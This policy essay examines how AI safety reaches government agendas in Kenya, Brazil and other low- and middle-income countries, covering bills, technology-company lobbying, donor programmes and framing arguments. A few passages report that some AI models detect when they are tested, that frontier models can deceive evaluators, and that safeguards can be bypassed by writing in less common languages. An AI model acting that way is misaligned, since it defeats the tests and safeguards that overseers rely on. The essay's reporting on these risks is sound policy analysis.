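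In February 2026, activists in Kenya asked the High Court in Kerugoya to stop the state from deploying "high-risk" AI systems, partly because of the danger to the 2027 election. The judge called the matter urgent but refused to grant such a wide order before hearing the government's side, according to Nairobi Leo's *Court Issues Fresh Orders Affecting AI Use in Kenya*. In November, the High Court gave the government and parliament until 13 May 2027 to complete a legal and policy framework for AI, though this may have been a different case. A court deadline is harder to ignore than a campaigner's letter, but it does not settle how strict the framework should be, and ministers could perhaps comply with a weak one.

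Digital workers had less success. Thirty-six petitioners, supported by content moderators and ride-hailing drivers, challenged a business bill that they feared would make it harder to sue multinationals that operate in Kenya through outsourcing firms. The Senate had already passed the bill, but in June a judge ruled the case premature because the National Assembly had not yet debated it, Radio Generation reports in *High Court rules Business Laws (Amendment) Bill challenge is premature*. Content moderators know from their own work how some AI companies' products harm the people who help make them, but this had not given them much influence over legislators.

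Journalists can supply evidence of harm. Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation, exposed a manipulated video that used a well-known Kenyan journalist's image to promote an investment scheme. Capital FM later reported that another Kenyan journalist, John-Allan Namu, had joined a new six-member council that will give governments independent advice on AI. The group behind the council complained that meetings on African AI strategy had plenty of experts on investment and regulation but very few people who could explain how AI would affect the public. The council cannot make rules, so its influence will depend on whether officials take its advice.

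### Brazil: a bill with a stronger sponsor

Brazil's AI bill had a much more powerful sponsor than Kenya's. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023 as Bill 2338. The Chamber of Deputies had passed a bill of mostly general principles in 2021, and the following year the Senate asked a commission of legal experts, led by a senior judge, to draft something more detailed. The commission's text gave rights to people affected by AI systems and imposed stricter duties on riskier systems.

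Industry groups argued that the bill would hold back innovation, and senators postponed votes on it during 2024. Musicians and other artists supported it because it would make AI companies pay for copyrighted work used in training. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 with the copyright provisions intact, but only after removing social media recommendation algorithms from the list of high-risk systems. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which also had to approve it.

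In both Brazil and Kenya, a legislator proposed the demanding bill, rather than the digital ministry. Brazil's bill had the support of the head of the Senate, experts who had agreed on a text, and artists whose income was at stake. In Kenya, one senator backed the bill while a ministry had a rival plan. This comparison fits the health studies, in which causes did better when their advocates were united and could reach powerful people. It doesn't prove that the sponsor made the difference, because Brazil is also richer and has more lawyers and academics who work on technology.

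The artists' part in the campaign shows how a safety bill can gain support for reasons unrelated to safety. The artists wanted payment, and a legislator could vote to please them without having any view on dangerous AI systems. Such allies may help advocates of AI safety, but they could lose interest once the bill has secured what they want.

### How much influence do technology companies have?

Large technology companies can affect an agenda in more ways than most domestic groups can. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) uses Kingdon's multiple streams theory to explain these companies' growing power over policy, and treats the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event that further concentrated power in the companies' hands. In Kingdon's terms, a company can fund research that affects which problems people notice, send specialists to help write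 proposals and pay lobbyists to win over politicians. A National University of Singapore poster about the study points to the companies' growing involvement in research and their spending on lobbying.

In a follow-up article, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) call these companies "super policy entrepreneurs". An ordinary policy entrepreneur, like the Belmaran official with her welfare bill, has one proposal and has to wait for the right minister, whereas a super policy entrepreneur is active in all three streams, at every stage of policymaking and in many policy areas at once. The term describes an ideal type, a simplified model for comparison with real cases, so it does not alone show that companies decided any particular policy. Their spending on lobbying does not show this either, because it measures effort rather than results.

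According to a feature from NUS, the researchers found fewer clashes between governments and large technology companies than they had expected. Companies may be getting their way quietly, but governments may also want the same things. A cabinet counting on outsourcing jobs can be wary of strict rules without any lobbying. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes governments' "complicity" in the industry's interference with regulation.

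In LMICs, the evidence that companies influence AI policy is suggestive but not conclusive. ICTworks' *How African Governments Can Create Effective Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2025) summarises an analysis of the strategies of Egypt, Mauritius and Rwanda, which warns that the current approach may mainly serve large technology companies and political interests. However, a ministry hoping for investment might write a strategy that suits a company without any influence from that company. In Kenya, the Senate committee said it was concerned for local start-ups. Foreign companies may also gain from the delay, but that does not mean they caused it.

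Foreign companies also gain influence by opening local offices, because ministers like to announce new jobs. A government would be unwise to give up much in return, since those offices can close. On 12 October 2026, five days after the Senate committee advised against Nyamu's bill, the Kenyan news site Techweez reported that Microsoft was shutting its Africa Development Centre in Nairobi.

There are good practical reasons to involve companies anyway. Orembo notes that even AI safety institutes examine frontier models largely through voluntary arrangements with the developers. Local businesses can also point out where a rule is unclear. Daniel Omwoyo, an IT expert interviewed by Capital FM, said that Kenyan businesses would want to know which systems counted as high-risk, what documents they would need, and whether they could test products under one coordinated scheme instead of several approval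 processes. The law's drafters would need to answer those questions even if no company asked them.

A ministry with no experts of its own cannot tell good technical advice from self-interested advice. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) describes companies' "narrative power", their ability to make their way of talking about AI seem natural. It argues that governments have made this easier by letting their technical expertise decline for decades. A company that says a safety test is impossible may be right, but the ministry needs someone else, perhaps at a local university, to check.

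It can also be hard to tell company expertise from independent expertise. One of the two designers of the study by Diallo and colleagues worked at Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, but the paper declares no competing interests. It advises African governments to strengthen data protection and consult the public more, which do not look like things Meta would ask for. But the paper also recommends clear guidelines on private companies' access to public data, so an official relying on it would want to know that one of its designers worked at Meta.

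To find out whether a company changed a policy, a researcher could compare drafts from before and after the company's submission. Brazil's decision to delete a provision on social media algorithms would be a good first case. The researcher would need to know who first asked for the deletion, and whether the senators who supported it had opposed regulating social media before any company approached them.

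## What do donors, foreign experts and international bodies change?

Foreign governments, foundations and international bodies also try to influence AI policy in these countries. The British High Commission, for example, funded the writing of Kenya's AI policy. These outsiders have clearly affected what governments write about AI, but there is much less evidence that they have changed what governments fund or enforce.

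### Five channels of influence

Outsiders can promote norms, pay for staff and research, draft texts, train officials and convene meetings. Each channel can produce something visible while the government's priorities stay the same:

| Channel | What it can easily produce | What would suggest a change in priority |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting norms | A minister endorses a declaration on safe AI | She makes the same argument at home, against colleagues who disagree |
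| Paying for staff and research | A new centre opens | The government pays for the posts when the grant ends |
| Drafting texts | A national strategy gains a chapter on safety | The cabinet gives the chapter a budget, deadlines and a responsible agency |
| Training officials | Officials receive certificates | They reject a system that they would previously have bought |
| Convening summits | Governments sign a joint statement | A ministry takes and carries out a decision that it had been postponing |

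Belmara's strategy has a non-binding chapter on trustworthy AI. If a foreign consultant wrote it, the chapter may reflect the consultant's views more than the cabinet's. Even the signs in the last column are inconclusive, because a government may have been planning to act anyway.

Comparing Kenya's draft AI policy with the final version could help show whether outside experts influenced it. Kenya's ICT ministry published the draft in July 2026. In September, researchers presented the *International AI Safety Report 2026* at Daystar University, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy*. The British High Commissioner spoke about the two countries' partnership on AI safety, and a senior official from Kenya's ICT Security Directorate took part. One of the report's findings was that some AI models can detect when they are being tested, so tests may miss dangerous capabilities.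 If the final policy addresses this problem and the draft did not, the presentation may have helped, though officials could also have read about the problem elsewhere.

### How policies spread between countries

Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy from one government to others. Data-protection laws are a well-documented example. Segun and colleagues report that 36 of Africa's 54 countries have one, and many governments have looked to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a model. Political scientists usually distinguish four mechanisms that could explain this:

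- **Learning.** A government adopts a law because it has seen the law work elsewhere. Officials would study how other countries enforced their laws, and leave out the parts that failed.
- **Emulation.** A government copies a law because governments it respects have one, without much evidence about results. Copied wording that makes little sense locally would be a sign of this.
- **Competition.** A government acts to avoid losing business. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate, so an outsourcing company with European customers may want its own government to pass a similar law.
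- **Coercion.** A stronger government or a lender makes the law a condition of something else, such as a loan or a trade agreement.

Scholars call the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) credits this effect with making the GDPR a widely accepted model, but does not test which mechanism was at work. The figure of 36 countries is consistent with all four mechanisms. If competition mattered most, countries that sell more data services to Europe should have passed their laws earlier. If learning mattered most, governments should have waited to see results from the first countries to pass laws.

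The mechanism that spread data protection laws matters because AI safety lacks some of the same incentives. The EU can offer easier data transfers to a country with an adequate privacy law, but nobody offers a comparable reward for preparing for frontier risks. Competition could even weaken safety rules if governments think lighter rules will attract investment. Emulation is probably easier, but it can leave a country with a law it cannot enforce. Critics cited by Okolo and Raji make this complaint about the spread of EU rules to poorer countries.

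Governments adapt what they borrow. The African Union's AI strategy shares some language with the EU's AI Act, but it sorts risks differently and has separate categories for environmental harm and threats to African values. One of Nigeria's AI bills requires risk assessment without adopting the EU's risk levels.

Data-protection laws may have done more for AI safety than AI policy documents adopted from abroad, because some of these laws created regulators with legal powers, such as Kenya's data protection commissioner.

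### The money behind the African agenda

The white paper by Segun and colleagues came out of a network that British and Canadian aid largely pays for. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public research funder, and Sweden's aid agency started the programme, Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), in 2020 with CAD20 million for five years, according to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) joined for a second phase in 2024. *AI for Development* (2025), FCDO's annual review of the programme, gives the budget for that phase as £63.6 million over five years, of which £53 million (83%) was British.

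AI4D pays for much more than safety work. In the first year of its new phase it had 34 projects, including a tool to help Nigerian farmers grow yellow peppers and software that translates spoken English into Kenyan Sign Language. It also supports university laboratories and three centres that advise governments on policy. Although the programme is fairly small, FCDO reports that people with AI4D grants helped draft the AI strategies of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda, South Africa and the African Union.

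The effect of this access is harder to judge. FCDO gave the programme an A+ for its first year. Grantees had 22 meetings or other engagements with senior policymakers, and their evidence "informed" 11 new policies or regulations. Both figures exactly matched their targets. But they measure activity, and a ministry could cite a grantee's research in a policy without funding that policy.

From 2026, FCDO plans to judge AI4D's effect on policy by counting the African and Asian countries that improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI. But AI4D also funds the index, according to AI4D's *Global Index on Responsible AI*, and the index's producer, the Global Center on AI Governance, is one of the grantees that advise governments. The index may still be accurate, since more than 150 researchers collected and checked the evidence. However, it gives credit for written frameworks, so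 a programme can raise countries' scores by helping governments write strategies, even if nobody enforces them.

A higher rank is difficult to interpret. Nigeria, for example, climbed 42 places between the two editions, according to 360 Mozambique's *Nigeria Tops Africa in 2026 Global Responsible AI Index*, and AI4D grantees had contributed to its strategy. But the centre also changed how it measured countries in that time, so some of the climb may reflect the new method.

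Iluobe and Selvan's ratings allow a rough check that does not rely on the index. AI4D has laboratories in seven of the 13 countries whose strategies they rated:

| | Medium or higher on safety | Low on safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI4D laboratory | Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana, Rwanda, Ethiopia, South Africa | Senegal |
| No AI4D laboratory | Morocco | Côte d'Ivoire, Zambia, Benin, Egypt, Mauritania |

The difference is large, but AI4D may not have caused it. Donors may choose countries with strong universities and officials who already care about responsible AI. AI4D's first phase also funded only three laboratories, so some governments may have written their strategies before their laboratories opened; Rwanda's policy dates from 2022. Senegal has two laboratories, one of the three policy centres and a strategy that grantees helped to draft, yet that strategy rates low, so foreign help with drafting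 does not guarantee attention to safety.

### What the five-point plan led to

AI4D lists the white paper by Segun and colleagues among its research outputs. One of the paper's 25 authors works at IDRC, and several others work at organisations that AI4D funds, including a Ghanaian university and Niyel, a Senegalese advocacy firm. Another author, Rachel Adams, heads the Global Center on AI Governance and was a lead drafter of the African Union's strategy, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025).

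A fairly small group of people therefore helped write the continental strategy, measured how far governments fell short and proposed what to do next. Shiffman's health cases suggest that a united group like this can be effective. But a recommendation that appears in the strategy, the index and the white paper does not have three independent sources.

The white paper proposed five things. The table shows the most relevant developments since:

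| Proposal | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Base AI safety policy on human rights | Too general to trace to a particular decision |
| Set up an African AI safety institute | AI4D funded a hub at the University of Cape Town |
| Improve public understanding of AI | The Global Center on AI Governance launched a free online course, which over 1,000 people registered for |
| Build an early warning system, with tests in at least 25 African languages | No sign of the system yet, though AI4D and the Gates Foundation are funding work on African languages |
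| Hold a yearly African Union forum on AI safety | No sign of a yearly forum yet, though African ministers have met to discuss AI and security |

The white paper probably did not cause most of this. It appeared in August 2025 and the Cape Town hub opened in late September, so the funders must already have been planning it. FCDO had reported the £8 million investment in African languages that April, and the African Union's own strategy had called in 2024 for a yearly conference on AI safety. In these cases the white paper seems to have gathered existing plans into one agenda, which can be useful.

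The hub is IDRC's closest equivalent to the proposed institute, and the first AI4D laboratory to specialise in policy and governance. ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025) reports that it plans to spend three years on research, training and influencing policy. One of its main projects works with community organisations to record harms that AI does to women and girls. The hub has no power to inspect a company's model or stop a ministry from buying one. It would need a mandate from an African government or the African Union to do either.

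Who pays for the training also matters. The Global Center on AI Governance has worked with Google on training for African data protection authorities, some of which may one day have to investigate Google. Even if the course was excellent and fair, a regulator would be wise to have another source of training.

### Advisers who put adoption first

Other advisers mainly encourage governments to use more AI. The Tony Blair Institute, a non-profit founded by the former British prime minister, works with governments around the world. Its *Delivering AI Impact* (2026), written for the India AI Impact Summit, urges leaders of low- and middle-income countries to concentrate on using AI in public services. It says the constraints are usually practical, such as unreliable power, poor data and weak purchasing departments.

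The institute advises leaders not to regulate technologies that nobody has deployed yet, but in the next sentence it calls early and proportionate regulation essential. A government could follow both pieces of advice by setting general standards for data and purchasing early and waiting to write detailed rules for particular systems. But waiting would be a mistake with Belmara's welfare software, because the point of the bill was to test the software before it cut off anyone's pension. Waiting could also be a mistake with frontier risk, since hackers abroad could use an advanced model to attack Belmara's power grid even if nobody in Belmara had deployed that model.

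The difference from AI4D is smaller than it first appears. The institute wants governments to monitor AI systems, withdraw those that fail and give people a way to complain. It mentions a model for detecting pneumonia that was 20% less accurate on patients from other health systems than on those from the hospital where it was trained, which is a good reason to test a system locally before buying it. It also warns against publishing AI strategies that aren't tied to budgets. Checking for that tie is a stricter standard than counting strategies, and a safety advocate could readily adopt it.

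The main disagreement is about frontier risk. S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, writes in the institute's foreword that frontier risks matter but making AI useful and inclusive is more urgent for most countries. Ministers are likely to welcome this advice, because faster public services win more votes than an emergency plan that may never be needed.

The position of the World Bank, which lends to governments for digital projects, is harder to judge. At the India summit its vice-president for digital and AI, Sangbu Kim, said that developing countries should build safety into AI systems before using them on a large scale. He recommended exercises in which large technology companies help officials find weaknesses, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). But he was speaking at a session on safety, where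 one would expect such advice.

The World Bank's loan agreements would be better evidence. If the bank released money for a welfare system only after someone had tested it on local data, a finance ministry would have a strong reason to care about testing. This would be mildly coercive, and might have more effect than a well-written strategy. But officials might treat the test as the bank's requirement and drop it once the loan was paid out.

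### Regional bodies

The African Union's Executive Council endorsed its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. One of the strategy's 15 areas for action is technical standards for safety and security. The strategy recommends that governments develop rules for "advanced and complex AI Systems", so it comes closer to addressing frontier risk than most African national strategies do. It also called for an expert group on AI and peace, which the African Union has since appointed. But the strategy is not binding, so its effect depends on whether and how the 55 member states implement it.

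Only six African countries had AI strategies when the African Union adopted its own, according to Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?*. A year later, Okolo and Raji counted about 13 with a strategy or draft policy. The two counts use different definitions, and some governments had started drafting before the African Union finished. Capital FM also reports that governments are now developing frameworks that focus largely on growth, investment and competitiveness. The African Union's strategy may have encouraged governments to write AI policies without persuading them to say much about safety. The African Union plans to review progress in 2027.

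Ethiopia shows how the setting affects what governments say. Its foreign minister, Gedion Timothewos, chaired a ministerial meeting of the African Union's Peace and Security Council in April 2026 and called for regulation to deal with disinformation, cybercrime and terrorists' use of AI, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace*. Yet Iluobe and Selvan rated the Ethiopian government's speeches low on safety. Ministers naturally discuss threats at a security council and growth at an investment conference. Gedion's remarks would be better evidence that Ethiopia prioritises AI safety if he repeated them to its parliament during a budget vote.

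ASEAN, the South-East Asian regional association, set up an AI Safety Network in 2025 under Malaysia's chairmanship. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told the session in India that the network was meant to build each country's capacity as well as coordinate between countries. He also warned that standards have no effect unless an agency can enforce them. Members could easily join the network without ever creating such an agency. A researcher could judge the network's effect by checking whether members that lacked an agency in 2025 later funded one, and whether they had already been planning to.

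Regional bodies may be most useful when countries need to bargain. Zambia alone has little influence over an American AI developer, but the African Union could negotiate for all its members. Segun and colleagues suggest that a yearly forum could seek better security and fairer terms from technology companies. iAfrica's *Africa’s AI Push Needs Authority Limits for Autonomous Agents* reports that the African Union Commission brought African ambassadors together in Geneva on 7 September 2026 to coordinate their position on AI. A common position could give African governments some influence over risks from frontier AI, if they agree on more than wanting to be consulted.

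### The India summit and other global meetings

Unlike the Bletchley Park summit, the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was mainly about using AI to improve public services, though it included sessions on safety. AI Safety Connect, which brings policymakers and researchers together at each AI summit, ran a full day of talks and workshops as well as the panel at which Gobind and Kim spoke. Its sponsors included the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

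The panel covered problems that most national strategies leave out. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said a small state cannot set the rules for systems built elsewhere but can still turn scientific findings into policy. She gave the example of aviation authorities, which run tests and simulations before deciding how far apart aircraft must be. Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD, wanted companies and governments to report AI incidents through a shared system. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called for the leading companies to slow down.

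Poorer governments could join a shared reporting system at modest cost by naming an official to send and receive reports. They can do much less about how fast American laboratories develop AI. Gobind was the only minister from a middle-income country on the panel, so we cannot tell from it whether such governments found either proposal persuasive.

The summit also produced the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, whose aims include expanding testing for conditions in the Global South. In its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, the Global Center on AI Governance argued that the commitments need stronger implementation. The Indian government had announced its AI Safety Institute more than a year before the summit, so the summit could have influenced the institute's later work but cannot explain the original decision unless officials were already preparing to host.

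Governments now have many international meetings on AI to attend. *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (Munga, 2026) describes four UN-linked bodies or forums with overlapping AI agendas that met in Geneva in July 2026. One was a new commission co-chaired by Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame. Munga notes that an earlier UN commission on broadband made over 70 recommendations in 15 years but still missed several of its targets.

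For a small government, these meetings take up scarce staff time. Belmara has one official who works on AI oversight half-time. If she spends two weeks in Geneva and another two preparing her minister's speeches, she loses about a sixth of her time for AI oversight that year. The trip could be worth it if she returns with a test she can use on the welfare software, but not if she returns with only a joint statement.

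### Can one good submission matter?

Some people who work on AI policy in these countries believe that a little outside help can have a large effect. They say that ministries often adapt texts from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, or the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation. Few people comment on the drafts, so one well-written submission can change the result.

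This is plausible, because a ministry with two AI specialists has good reason to start from an existing text, and AI4D's grantees seem to have had little trouble getting involved in drafting. But the claim comes from people who do this work, and they are more likely to remember submissions that succeeded than those that got no reply. It will also not hold everywhere. Kenya's Senate received many submissions on its AI bill, and a large number asked it to wait.

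A researcher could test the claim by collecting every submission on, say, 20 draft policies and checking which suggestions appeared in the final texts. Wording may match because two people copied the same UNESCO paragraph, so the researcher would also need to ask officials what they had intended to write before they read the submissions. Even clear evidence of influence would show only that someone had changed a document. A clause letting a regulator inspect software may matter for years, but a new paragraph of principles probably won't.

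### Dependence on donors

Critics object that foreign donors push aside local concerns, and that the work stops when their funding ends. Orembo makes a related point about the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, where the safety session was about making national rules compatible, although countries had not agreed on what safety meant. South Africa's delegate asked for frameworks that reflected conditions in developing countries, and Pakistan's said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the standards.

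Donors can change priorities through what they fund, without telling anyone what to think. Suppose a Belmaran consumer group has been helping victims of voice-cloning fraud. A foundation offers it three years' funding to study loss of control over advanced AI, and its two best researchers move to the new project. Belmara now does more work on frontier risk, but fewer people are helping the fraud victims. If the foundation had paid for two new researchers instead, the group could have taken on this work without reducing its help for victims.

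The usual version of this complaint does not fit AI4D, because much of its safety work concerns harms that local people already face. A more plausible complaint is that by funding many useful applications alongside a little policy work, donors may strengthen the impression that AI is mainly an opportunity. But governments that want growth need little persuading of that, so the effect may be small.

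The worry that funding will run out is well founded. In early 2025, AI4D listed the American aid agency USAID among its funders, and USAID had also agreed to help pay for a computing project. The American government dismantled the agency later that year. AI4D continued because Britain and Canada were paying most of its costs, but their current commitment ends in March 2029. Scientists and officials at an African Union and EU event in October 2026 asked for predictable funding and a shared say in setting the agenda, according to The Brussels Times' *AU–EU partnership targets AI for tackling health, food security, and sustainability*.

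Defenders of foreign support reply that local advocates rarely succeed without it. Papua New Guinea's surgeons, for example, needed Australian money to train the network that later lobbied their government. The argument partly applies to AI safety, since few local organisations have the money to employ specialists. But it is hard to test, because donors are involved in so much of health policy in poorer countries that researchers have few cases without them for comparison. Brazil's AI bill passed the Senate with strong domestic support, which suggests that foreign donors are not always essential, at least in a large middle-income country.

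How donors pay probably matters more than whether they pay. Australia funded surgical training for people whom Papua New Guinea's hospitals wanted to employ. The donor scheme in Kilifi, Kenya, paid clinics that the county never agreed to fund itself. A donor who wants AI safety work to last could ask a ministry to pay a quarter of a post's salary in the first year and all of it by the fourth. If the ministry refuses, the donor learns something about its priorities before spending much money. The ministry may still care about the work, though, because a government in a debt crisis may be unable to promise anyone's salary four years ahead.

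## Do arguments and evidence change what officials prioritise?

A donor can fund an AI safety post, but someone still has to persuade a minister to keep it. Advocates disagree about which dangers to stress and how to present them, and have little evidence about which arguments work. Experiments show that officials often respond to good evidence about a cheap policy, but it is much less clear that evidence would make them give lasting attention to AI safety. One trial in Pakistan suggests that teaching officials about AI's faults may only make them less willing to use it.

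### Whose idea of safety?

At the opening of the UN's Geneva dialogue on AI in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres argued that safety would spread with the technology if countries agreed on how to test AI systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. Orembo objects that countries do not yet agree on what safety is. She contrasts deployment risks with model risks, which come from what an AI system can do and are close to frontier risks. AI safety institutes mostly test for model risks, such as whether a model deceives its evaluators or could help someone make a biological weapon. However, many of the harms Africans experience arise in deployment.

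A model can therefore pass every frontier test and still do harm in a country where nobody tested it. A UN scientific panel reported that machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Neither a test of whether a model helps with weapons nor a medical test in English would reveal that mistake.

She also argues that the usual remedies depend on institutions that can act on them. A company's transparency report is useful where journalists read it, a regulator can investigate and a court can award damages. Without these, the company can publish the same report and face no consequences.

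By her account, the people at the Geneva safety session talked past one another. Scientists warned that frontier models had proved capable of deceiving humans, a middle group of governments wanted compatible national systems built on common standards, and most governments from the Global South argued about power and capacity. Costa Rica's science minister observed that when a few places hold most AI infrastructure, most of the evidence about AI's risks comes from those places. This is one person's summary, and it is better evidence of what governments say to one another than of what they would fund at home.

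Others reply that frontier risks reach every country. Ee and Kraprayoon (2025), in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia’s expertise and engagement*, give the example of scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. The UN estimates that hundreds of thousands of people work in the region's scam centres, many of them trafficked. AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps with little supervision, could let the gangs running these centres attempt far more scams at once. In one early test, an agent completed only 36% of scams, but today's agents are much more capable. Ee and Kraprayoon also worry about terrorist groups and foreign spies using AI for cyberattacks.

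The two sides disagree less than it seems. Ee and Kraprayoon want developers to test safeguards in South-East Asian languages, because criminals can sometimes bypass a model's safeguards by writing in a less common language. Orembo wants an African Union safety institute that would pool scarce experts and test imported frontier systems as well as ordinary ones. A laboratory that tested models in Swahili could therefore look for both dangerous mistranslations and weak safeguards.

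They would probably disagree about what to do first. If Belmara's half-time AI official spends this year checking the welfare software, she can't also write an emergency plan for an AI-assisted attack on the power grid.

### Growth, sovereignty or security

Whichever danger they choose, advocates also need an external frame, a way of presenting it that appeals to leaders. Three are common:

| Frame | Argument to a minister | What it could lead to | How it could miss the point |
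|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | People and investors will trust AI that someone has tested | Testing rules for banks and clinics | The government adopts only the rules that investors notice |
| Sovereignty | A country that cannot test foreign AI has to take foreign companies' word for it | A national testing laboratory | The money goes to a national computing centre |
| National security | Criminals and hostile states will use AI against the country | Better cyber-defence and fraud prevention | The police buy untested surveillance tools |

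Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue for the innovation frame in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*. ("Global Majority" means roughly the same countries as "Global South".) Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) call the choice between safety and innovation a "false dichotomy" in a related conference abstract, *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*. The frame is attractive because African leaders' speeches on AI are mostly about growth.

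Wiaterek and colleagues support the argument with three examples. Kenyans took up the mobile payment service M-PESA partly because its security reassured them. A ransomware attack in 2022 hit more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies and cost about 2.4% of annual GDP. The third example is a nuclear plant at Bataan, on which the Philippines spent over US$2 billion and which never operated. Wiaterek and colleagues present it as a warning against ignoring local risks.

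These examples show that safety can help a technology succeed, but not that it usually does. M-PESA also met a great need, because many Kenyans had no bank account. A fair test would include secure services that failed and insecure ones that spread. Wiaterek and colleagues also say that public trust in AI is already high in these countries. If so, a digital minister could reasonably answer that people are using AI anyway. The argument works better as a warning that one bad scandal could destroy this trust.

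Appeals to sovereignty can support safety testing. Wiaterek and Perlo argue that clear local safety priorities can strengthen a country's control over its digital systems, and Orembo points out that a country unable to evaluate imported AI depends on evidence from elsewhere. But people also appeal to sovereignty for other goals. *The future is not paperwork*, a column in the Pakistani newspaper The News, calls the use of foreign models "digital sharecropping" and demands domestic computing power, a data law and models that understand Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi and Pashto. A government could meet all these demands and still deploy a domestic model that wrongly cuts off pensions.

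Leicht argues forcefully for the security frame in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, a January 2026 essay. By "middle powers" he means countries other than the United States and China, though many of his examples are European. He argues that neither great power will let other countries decide how its companies develop AI. In his view, safety advocates who ask a middle power to try are asking it to use scarce influence on a global mission, and they then lose credibility on matters its government does control, such as defences against AI misuse. He wants advocates to start from the national interest, and expects governments that understand the threat to pay for defences because they cannot regulate the models.

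His evidence is better for the first step than for the others. Delays in enforcing the EU's AI Act, and the weak response to a call at the UN for "red lines" on AI, suggest that outsiders have trouble constraining American companies. But they don't show that advocates lost credibility with any particular ministry. His expectation that governments would then pay for defences is also more plausible for Europe than for poorer countries. European governments are already rearming and could add AI defences to their larger military budgets, whereas a finance ministry in a debt crisis may accept that the threat is real and still have no money for defences.

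The national interest does not always point towards safety either. In an interview summarised by Tom Reed, Leicht proposes that a group of allied democracies spend about US$500 billion over four years on their own frontier models. That might make them more independent, but it would also add another developer to the race.

In an online discussion of Leicht's essay, Oladimeji thinks that Nigeria's national and global aims go together. In this view, a Nigerian policymaker who understands misuse and failures of oversight can protect Nigerians and also contribute more at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. This is plausible, but it is an advocate's judgement about what should work.

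All these writers argue for a frame without testing it on officials. A test would be fairly simple, because the same proposal can often be presented in several frames. Testing Belmara's welfare software, for example, could reassure pensioners, let the state check a foreign vendor's claims and reveal weaknesses that criminals could use to steal benefits. Researchers could send officials the same bill with a randomly chosen covering letter, each version using a different frame, and compare how many officials in each group asked for a meeting or found money for the bill.

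### Research evidence and Brazilian mayors

Brazil has 5,570 municipalities, each with an elected mayor, so researchers can run experiments there on whole local governments. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran one with the national confederation of municipalities, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). Their sample was 1,818 mayors attending a convention in Brasília in 2016. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes.

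Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they were sending such letters. In the uninvited group, 32% of municipalities were sending them. Attending the session raised a municipality's chance of doing so by 10 percentage points.

However, only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended. The average effect of an invitation was therefore much smaller:

0.379 × 10 ≈ 3.8 percentage points

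Roughly 334 mayors went to the session, and about 33 of their municipalities were sending letters because of it. That is a good result for 45 minutes, but inviting 100 mayors can be expected to lead only about four extra municipalities to act.

Hjort and colleagues found that the session had no effect on another common tax policy, so it had not simply made mayors think more about tax. They acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well. The mayors also heard about the letters through an organisation they already trusted.

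A smaller experiment tested whether evidence changed the beliefs of 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities. The officials estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then learn what a real study had found by giving up tickets in a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about US$36. They changed their estimates more after seeing large studies than small ones, but about a quarter did not change them at all.

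### How officials weigh good and bad news

Changing one's mind is only useful if one changes it by the right amount. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared people's reactions to new evidence with a standard rule from statistics:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

Here k is the weight that a person gives the study, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (accept its result completely). It should depend on variance, a measure of uncertainty:

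k = variance of old estimate ÷ (variance of old estimate + variance of study result)

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a study finds a rise of 4. If her estimate and the study's are equally uncertain, the weight on the study, k, is 1/2, and she should now expect a rise of 3 points. If the study's variance is three times hers, k is 1/4 and she should expect 2.5.

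Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They asked each person to estimate a programme's effect, then showed them invented results, randomly varying how precise the results were and whether they were better or worse than the estimate. People revised their estimates more after better results than after worse ones, and made too little allowance for precision. As a result, they could expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule would give, and the range they were confident contained the true effect was 31% too narrow.

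Only 21% of the sample were policymakers. The rest were researchers and staff of aid agencies and development banks. Bias did not differ significantly between the groups, though with about 84 policymakers the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The policymakers did start out more optimistic and more certain than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes.

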